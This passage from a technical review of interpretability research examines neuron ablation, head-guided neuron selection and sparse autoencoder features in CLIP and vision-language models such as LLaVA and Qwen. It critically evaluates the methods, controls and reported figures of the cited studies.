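In Qwen and Pangea, the neurons with the largest margins matter mainly for their own culture. In LLaVA, disabling the neurons selected by entropy did the most damage, but the damage was the same for every culture. This is likely because this version of the entropy method first builds a common pool of low-entropy neurons and then picks the most frequently active ones for each culture, so different cultures can end up with nearly the same neurons. Testing only the matching culture would have made entropy look like the best method for LLaVA.

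LLaVA may also have fewer culture-sensitive neurons. The standard deviation of a neuron's activity across cultures exceeded its mean for 12.3% of neurons in Qwen but only 0.03% in LLaVA.

Disabling random neurons changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.0 points. The neurons chosen for other cultures are a better control than random ones, because the researchers selected them in the same way and they are probably similar in activity. The difference between the two columns is good evidence of selectivity on average. The evidence is much weaker for single cultures, many of which have only 100 to 200 test questions. When Zhao and colleagues divided the Indian questions by language, disabling the neurons for Marathi raised accuracy on the Marathi questions by 4 points, or about four questions.

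It is also unclear what makes these neurons selective. A neuron that is most active on questions about Chile might respond to mountains or a particular dish rather than to Chilean culture in general. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the neurons are used only for culture. Comparing photographs of the same kind of object from different countries would help separate the effect of culture from the effect of the objects shown.

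The paper's introduction places culture-sensitive neurons mostly in middle and late layers, but in its detailed results, where they appear to be depends on both the model and the score used to select them. In Qwen, they cluster in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8 of 28, with fewer in deeper layers. In LLaVA, the neurons selected by distance from the average are mainly in layers 15 to 24, while relatively more of those selected by margin are in layers 0 to 6.

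Neuron activity can also help researchers choose which layers to train, without any claim about single neurons. In *Language-Specific Layer Matters*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the share of active neurons in each layer for questions in six languages. They trained only the layers where this share varied most, the first five of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, to translate questions into English. Average accuracy on a multilingual test rose from 52.6% to 56.8%, compared with 54.0% when they trained all layers on multilingual instructions. The two versions used different training data, so the choice of layers may explain only part of the difference.

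### Neurons shared by text-only and vision-language models

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models with and without image input use the same neurons to solve mathematical problems. They call a row or column of a weight matrix a "neuron", and they include the matrices that produce attention queries, keys and values. Most of the shared units are in the key matrices, so the study is largely about attention rather than MLP neurons.

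A unit counts as activated if removing it changes its layer's output by more than a set amount on every problem. The text models solved word problems, and the vision-language models solved geometry problems with diagrams. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 6,312 units were activated in at least one model, and 4,703 of them (74.5%) were activated in both. In four other pairs of models, the overlap was between 48% and 72%.

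Some overlap is expected because the models in each pair come from the same language model family, Qwen2.5 or Llama 3. The selection also does not compare mathematics with other tasks, so a unit that the model needs to produce any text at all would pass too. Repeating the selection with ordinary text would show how many of the shared units are specific to mathematics.

The shared units appear to have a general role, because disabling them reduced performance to zero on every benchmark in all three vision-language models tested. One benchmark, POPE, tests whether a model can tell if an object appears in a picture. Random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the models no longer produced valid answers. Disabling the same number of random units from the same layers and matrices lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's POPE score only from 86.2 to 75.9. Cui and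 colleagues conclude that the shared units are both necessary for inference and specific to it, but their results support only the claim that the units are necessary.

They also amplified single units and recorded which words the models then wrote most often. GPT-4o classified 80.4% of the units in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as related to mathematics. But the models were solving mathematical problems, so their answers would contain many mathematical words anyway.

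Cui and colleagues also moved the weights of the shared units in the vision-language models partway towards their values in the text models. This raised accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, from 52.5% to 75.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only from 54.5% to 55.4% in the 7B version. The comparisons with other merging formulas also used the shared units, so changing the same number of random units would be a better test of whether the selection matters.

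### Using attention heads to choose neurons

Wang and colleagues combined the two levels of analysis in a method called HONES. It first finds the attention heads that matter for a task and then looks for neurons whose contribution depends on those heads:

1. It replaces one head's output with the average of the other heads in the same layer and measures how far the task score falls. It keeps the 30 most important heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 25 most important in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
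2. It calculates each neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer at the last input token. This is similar to Pan and colleagues' score for single words, but it combines the vectors of all tokens in the answer. For captions, rarer words count more.
3. It replaces each important head again and recalculates the contributions. Neurons whose contributions fall most get the highest scores.

With $c_n$ for neuron $n$'s contribution in the intact model, $c_n^{(h)}$ for its contribution without head $h$, and $w_h$ for the head's share of the total importance, the score is

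$$I_n=\sum_h w_h\;\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;c_n-c_n^{(h)})\big]$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over examples. Suppose there are two important heads with weights of 0.75 and 0.25:

| Neuron | Intact model | Without head 1 | Without head 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.08 |

Neuron B contributes more to the answer, but neuron A ranks higher because its contribution depends on the heads.

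In CLIP, the second-order effect traces a neuron's output through later heads, while HONES traces a head's effect on later neurons. Replacing a head cannot change neurons in earlier layers, so HONES misses neurons that prepare the information the heads collect, including those active only on image tokens. This may partly explain why the selected neurons were concentrated in layers 10 to 20 and beyond layer 25.

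Wang and colleagues tested four tasks on the same 12,000 photographs: answering questions, reading text inside a marked box, writing captions, and finding the right caption among 50. Because the photographs were the same, differences between the groups of neurons can't come from different images. They used 7,000 photographs to choose neurons and 3,000 to test the effect of disabling them. The table shows the relative loss in performance after disabling 1% of neurons. For example, if accuracy on questions fell from 65.2% to 47.4%, the relative loss is 27.3%.

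| Neurons chosen with | Questions (LLaVA) | Reading (LLaVA) | Captions (LLaVA) | Matching (LLaVA) | Average (LLaVA) | Average (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important heads | 27.3% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 7.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Random heads | 9.7% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 1.5% | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| No heads | 10.2% | 4.5% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Random neurons | 0.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

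The comparison with random heads is the most useful because it shows that the advantage comes largely from using the right heads, not just from disturbing the model. On question answering, the only task where the researchers compared the two methods, HONES also did better than QRNCA, which ranks neurons by gradients without choosing heads first. The losses were 27.3% in LLaVA and 36.5% in Qwen with HONES, against 20.8% and 24.5% with QRNCA. Heads therefore help to choose neurons, but the gain over a good neuron-only method is much smaller than the gain over HONES without heads.

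HONES also beat three rankings based on activations alone, but these comparisons are less informative because HONES, unlike those rankings, uses the correct answers to select neurons. The entropy ranking, meant to represent *MMNeuron*, also differs from the score described above. It measures how unpredictably a neuron switches on and off within a single task and ranks the most unpredictable neurons highest, so its poor results are weak evidence of how *MMNeuron*'s own score would perform. For each of the three rankings, the reported loss for reading is the same in LLaVA and Qwen (10.40%, 15.50% and −1.87%), which is probably an error.

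### Damage to other tasks

Neurons can be among the top 1% for several tasks, so Wang and colleagues divided them into groups by the tasks they share. These are the relative losses in LLaVA for neurons selected for only one task, with negative numbers for improvements:

| Neurons selected only for | Questions | Reading | Captions | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
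| Reading | −0.5% | 6.5% | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Captions | 0.5% | −2.0% | 6.2% | −0.2% |
| Matching | 0.3% | −2.3% | −2.7% | 2.7% |

Disturbing each group of neurons harmed that group's own task the most. This pattern is better evidence of task selectivity than any single row, because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. If reading were simply fragile, disturbing any group would harm it most. In Qwen, the pattern held for three groups, but disturbing the matching neurons reduced performance on questions (1.95%) slightly more than on matching (1.8%).

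Disabling some shared groups did more damage. Disabling the neurons shared only by question answering and matching reduced question-answering performance by 10.7% in LLaVA and 26.0% in Qwen, compared with 0.2% and 1.25% for random groups of the same size. For every task, the shared group that mattered most included question-answering neurons, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that these neurons form a hub. But they report the effect of disabling each shared group only on the tasks that define it, so its importance for other tasks is unknown.

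The group of neurons most important for captions was also used for reading, perhaps because many of the photographs contained writing. To test this, the researchers covered the writing. In LLaVA, the performance loss from disabling this group then fell from 14.3% to 4.4%, while the loss from disabling the neurons shared only by captions and questions rose from 5.0% to 11.0%. Qwen showed the same shift.

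A check on other datasets is less convincing. For each of the four tasks, the largest loss reported for any neuron group is identical to Qwen's loss on the original photographs with the full top 1% of neurons disabled. Different neurons and different images are unlikely to give the same four numbers, so the check needs repeating.

### Better controls for neuron groups

As in the caption studies, random neurons are a weak control if many of them are barely active. A fair random group would match the selected neurons in layer, activation and output weight norm. Jiang and colleagues came closer to this by giving random neurons activations as high as those of the register neurons.

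Setting neurons to zero can also give misleading results by removing a constant that the model needs, as it did for CLIP's register neurons. Zhao and colleagues also set activations to zero, so this may have caused part of the damage they measured. Replacing each activation with its average over all cultures would test whether the differences between cultures matter.

Researchers should also check that the model still gives valid answers. Zhao and colleagues found that the models generally still chose one of the four options, and that some of the new answers were wrong but plausible. These results fit a loss of particular knowledge better than they fit a general breakdown.

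Amplifying neurons can complement these tests. Wang and colleagues trained one scaling factor for each neuron in a task's most important shared group, without changing the model's weights. LLaVA's accuracy on questions rose from 65.2% to 67.3%, compared with 65.3% when they scaled random neurons. Because the factors were trained on correct answers, the gain shows that scaling these neurons can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on them.

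Even a group of neurons that affects only one task may serve it in several ways. Disabling the group could impair reading, for example, because its neurons help the model recognise letters or follow the instruction to transcribe. Wang and colleagues examined which words lost support when they disabled each group. In one example from LLaVA, the neurons selected only for reading supported words such as "transcribe" and "text", while those shared with question answering supported fragments of the word in the picture. If this holds for more examples, the neurons most specific to reading help the model recognise the task, and the shared neurons help it recognise the letters.

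## 2024 to 2026: Sparse features compared with neurons

A group of neurons that affects only one task can still be hard to describe, because its neurons may be polysemantic. Since 2024, researchers have tried to address this in CLIP with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned directions called features. Sparse autoencoders learn these directions from activations alone, unlike sparse text decomposition, which builds a neuron's effect from existing words.

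### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher first runs many images through CLIP and records the vector $x$ at one layer. The autoencoder's encoder compares each vector with a large set of learned directions. In the common Top-K version, it keeps the $K$ largest results and sets the others to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that remain:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b))\big),\qquad \hat x=W_d\,z+b$$

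Here $z$ contains the feature activations, each column of $W_d$ is a feature's direction, and $b$ is a learned constant. Training adjusts all of these to lower

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. The basic Top-K version leaves out the second term because $K$ already limits the number of active features.

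Take two polysemantic neurons, one active on ships and cars, the other on cars and dogs. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for ships, (0.6, 0.8) for cars and (0, 1) for dogs, with $b=0$ and $K=1$. The table shows the feature values before the Top-K step, with the one it keeps in bold:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Ship feature | Car feature | Dog feature | Reconstruction |
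|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 5 | 0 | **5** | 3 | 0 | (5, 0) |
| Car | 3 | 4 | 3 | **5** | 4 | (3, 4) |
| Dog | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | **5** | (0, 5) |
| Ship and dog | 5 | 5 | 5 | **7** | 5 | (4.2, 5.6) |

The first three images each get one correct feature and no reconstruction error. The picture of a ship and a dog gets the car feature, although it shows no car. Its squared error is only 1, or 2% of the vector's squared length, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right.

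### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on the class token of CLIP's ViT-L/14, with about 20 active features per image. To compare features with the original coordinates of CLIP's vectors, they introduced a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other. They rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. With $\tilde a_i$ for the rescaled activation on image $i$, and $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of two images according to another encoder, usually DINOv2, the score is

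$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j}$$

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) gives this version of the formula. The formula printed in the 2025 paper divides by the number of image pairs instead, which could not produce the scores near 1 in that paper's tables.

The results below are for CLIP's final embedding. They come from a "Matryoshka" autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the embedding from small subsets of its features as well as from the full set, so that the first features represent general concepts.

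| Units | Number | Average score | Best score | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Features | 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 66.8% |
| Features | 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74.1% |
| Features | 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 77.6% |
| Features | 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78.2% |

Even with the same number of units, about 90% of features scored higher than the original coordinates. But the average feature scored much lower than the best one, and a feature can score 1.00 just because only a few nearly identical images activate it. Increasing sparsity to one active feature per image raised the average score to 0.37, but the autoencoder then reconstructed only 31.3% of the variance.

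The researchers checked the score against human judgement with 1,000 pairs of image sets. Each set contained the 16 images that activated one unit most, and three people chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score for 79% of pairs. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. These results support the score as a measure of how focused a unit's top images are. The researchers didn't test images that moderately activated a unit, which Zimmermann and colleagues had found much harder for people to predict.

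### Why the original coordinates score so low

The original coordinates score 0.01 partly because of the formula. A sparse feature is exactly zero on most images, so only the images that activate it count toward its score. A coordinate of CLIP's embedding can be positive or negative, and rescaling puts an average image near the middle of the range, so that image still counts.

Suppose two pictures of parrots have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A feature that is active only on the parrots scores 0.9. Suppose also that a coordinate has a value of 2 on both parrots, 0 on 98 other images and −2 on one more. Rescaling changes the value to 1 for the parrots and 0.5 for each of the 98 images, so the coordinate scores less than 0.001 even though the parrots still activate it most.

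The published figures fit this explanation. The coordinates averaged 0.0135 at every layer tested when DINOv2 was used to measure image similarity. With a smaller CLIP model used instead, they averaged about 0.48 at every layer, in both CLIP and SigLIP, a similar image-and-text model. These numbers are probably close to the average similarity between pairs of ImageNet pictures. A fairer comparison would set all but the strongest activations to zero before calculating the score.

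Pach and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they belong to the residual stream or the final embedding, where there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a concept. Comparing the features with MLP neurons would be a harder test, since Gandelsman and colleagues had found that each MLP neuron significantly affects only a small share of images.

### Other judges and newer encoders

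The score also depends on the encoder used to compare the images. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP-2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 in DINOv3. Monosemanticity scores were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

One proposed measure needs no outside encoder. It takes the images that activate a feature and compares which of the autoencoder's features are active on each. If features 1, 2 and 3 are active on one image and features 2, 3 and 4 on another, the images share two of four features, an overlap of 0.5. The feature's score is the average overlap. However, the score depends on the rest of the dictionary (the autoencoder's full set of features). A good "dog" feature could score low if the dictionary also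 has a separate feature for every breed.

Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a vision transformer trained on class labels. They added a penalty on the activations that the Top-K step discards, so that a feature stays near zero unless it is among the strongest. With $K=64$ on ImageNet, this raised the average monosemanticity score from 0.464 to 0.505 in CLIP and from 0.576 to 0.591 in SigLIP 2, with equally good reconstruction. The study scored each model's features using that model's own encoder, so SigLIP 2's higher scores don't show that its features are clearer than CLIP's. It also didn't compare the features with neurons.

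### Steering LLaVA through CLIP's features

A feature may have little influence on the output even if the images that activate it most are similar. To test this influence, Pach and colleagues placed an autoencoder after the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B and set one feature to a chosen value on every image token, without changing the language model. For example, raising the feature's activation from 2 to 100 adds 98 times its direction to the token.

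Researchers gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a "pencil" feature, the poem began to describe attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils. Setting features for knives or laptops to negative values made LLaVA leave those objects out of its descriptions but still name others in the picture.

In a broader test, the researchers asked LLaVA to describe a white image in one word and set each of 1,000 features to 100 in turn. The average CLIP similarity between the word and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet pictures had an average similarity of 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones. Steering closed about two thirds of the gap between the original answers and a correct name. They did not report the same test with MLP neurons or other directions, so the result shows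 that features can steer LLaVA, but not that they steer it better than the alternatives would.

### How many features can steer CLIP?

Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas had already extracted features from CLIP's image encoder in 2024. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many such features can control the output. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on the residual stream of each layer of ViT-B/32. They then set a feature to a high value and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. With $p_v$ and $\tilde p_v$ for the probability of word $v$ before and after steering, a feature's steerability is

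$$S_f=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal I}\sum_v\big(\tilde p_v(I)-p_v(I)\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of test images. If the words all start near zero and steering moves all the probability to one of them, the result is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over four words, the result is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. The researchers' threshold of 0.10 therefore corresponds to about ten words. These words need not be related: a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores as high as one that promotes two kinds of tree.

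In layer 11, the last one, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) passed the threshold, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word. Typically 10% to 15% of features passed in the deeper layers, and the share was similar for the original coordinates. But the features gave access to more words, about 550 compared with about 50 for the coordinates in a sample of a quarter of the units in layer 11.

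That advantage comes from the size of the dictionary. There are about 192 words for the 768 coordinates, or one for every four, compared with one for every 22 features. The coordinates are again dimensions of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

The test also shows little about how CLIP normally uses a feature. The researchers set features to 150, a value beyond which the output stopped changing. In the last layer, such a large value makes the token's vector point almost entirely along the feature's direction, so the test mainly finds the words closest to that direction. Steering with directions calculated from the words' own text embeddings would be a useful baseline.

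### Removing hair colour, backgrounds and written words

Joseph and colleagues also suppressed features to correct CLIP's mistakes. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they looked for features more active on blond people and set those features to zero when CLIP classified gender. In layers 7 and 8, this raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 77.8% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, the set of birds on misleading backgrounds, the best result was a rise from 22.4% to 24.6%, in layer 2. When they let accuracy in other groups fall by up to 4%, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% for CelebA (layer 9) and 36.6% for Waterbirds (layer 5).

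Suppressing original coordinates chosen in the same way reached only 80.6% on CelebA and did not change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. This is evidence that the sparse features separate concepts that the coordinates mix. But a value of zero means "absent" only for a feature, so mean ablation, which sets each coordinate to its average value, would make the comparison fairer.

To defend CLIP against typographic attacks, the researchers suppressed 495 features in the last layer. They compared this with Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token before the class name in the text encoder's input. The table gives accuracy on three sets of attacked images:

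| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppressing the features alone beat Defense-Prefix on only one of the three sets, by one point, although the paper's abstract claims state-of-the-art performance. Combining the two methods did best or tied for best on all three. Suppressing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points.

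### Features that change between training runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features when their starting weights differed. Top-K autoencoders depended more on the starting weights than those trained with the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

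Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend sparse features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones individually have little effect. The unstable features also reflect structure that recurs across runs. For example, one run may produce features at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane, and another may produce features at 45 and 135 degrees. None of these features match, but both pairs span the same plane.

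*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matching features from different training runs have the same effect in image encoders. Li removed a feature from every token, recomputed the later layers and recorded the change in the output, then repeated this with the feature's closest match from another run. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most 25% of the first change's squared length. For example, if removing one feature changes the output by (4, 0) and removing its match changes it by (3, 1), the ratio is 2/16 = 12.5%, and the pair passes.

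| Encoder and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

None of the pairs passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, so the matches are not due to chance. But in SigLIP, most features had no match with nearly the same effect. The autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, and training on more might give more stable features.

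Doubling the dictionary size to 6,144 features lowered the share of passing pairs in DINOv2's layer 11 from 70% to 41%. One possible reason is that larger dictionaries split concepts, so that one run has a "dog" feature and another has several features for breeds. Li tested this by replacing each feature with a combination of up to eight features from the other run. In SigLIP this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,057 to 1,058, so simple splitting doesn't explain most of the failures.

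Autoencoders with random directions, a baseline for reconstruction, explained 86% of the variance in SigLIP, compared with 90% for fully trained ones, although they used 929 active features per token instead of 223. Good reconstruction alone is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's features match the model's own concepts.

### Choosing between neurons and features

Neurons are part of CLIP itself, so describing them requires no extra training. Their contributions add up exactly to the MLP layer's output, apart from a constant. A researcher using an autoencoder has to choose the number of features, the sparsity and the starting weights. The autoencoder also leaves some of the activation unexplained, and even the largest dictionaries for CLIP's class token missed more than a fifth of the variance. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which steers CLIP with sparse features, reports that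 steering can reduce performance on data that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

Features are not always simpler to read than neurons. The autoencoder for one layer of ViT-B/32 has 49,152 features, more than the 36,864 neurons in all 12 MLP layers. In one of Joseph and colleagues' autoencoders, 300 to 700 features were active on a typical image patch, compared with the 768 coordinates they replaced. Splitting a neuron's contribution into neuron-head pairs can also give simpler parts, without any training.

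The main argument for sparse features is that each can represent a single concept, even if that concept shares a neuron with others or is spread across several neurons. For example, a feature could represent San Francisco, which seems to have no neuron of its own in CLIP. A feature in the residual stream can also combine contributions from attention heads and neurons, so it doesn't show which of them computed the concept.

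Research on language models suggests that the choice between sparse features and neurons may be less clear-cut. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that MLP neurons are a practical basis for tracing how a model reaches its output, and that new dictionary methods should be compared with them. It acknowledges that a reasonably complete explanation still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

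In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined transcoders, which learn sparse features that imitate an MLP layer instead of reconstructing a single vector. Each feature has an input direction and an output direction, as a neuron does. In 13 transcoders for language models, a substantial share of the active features in late layers closely matched a single neuron in both directions. The other features varied more between training runs.

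These results may not hold for CLIP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggests that recent language models have sparse neurons partly because their MLP layers use gating, in which one set of values multiplies another. CLIP's neurons use a plain GELU instead. Training transcoders on CLIP's MLP layers and looking for features that match single neurons would directly test whether the results hold.
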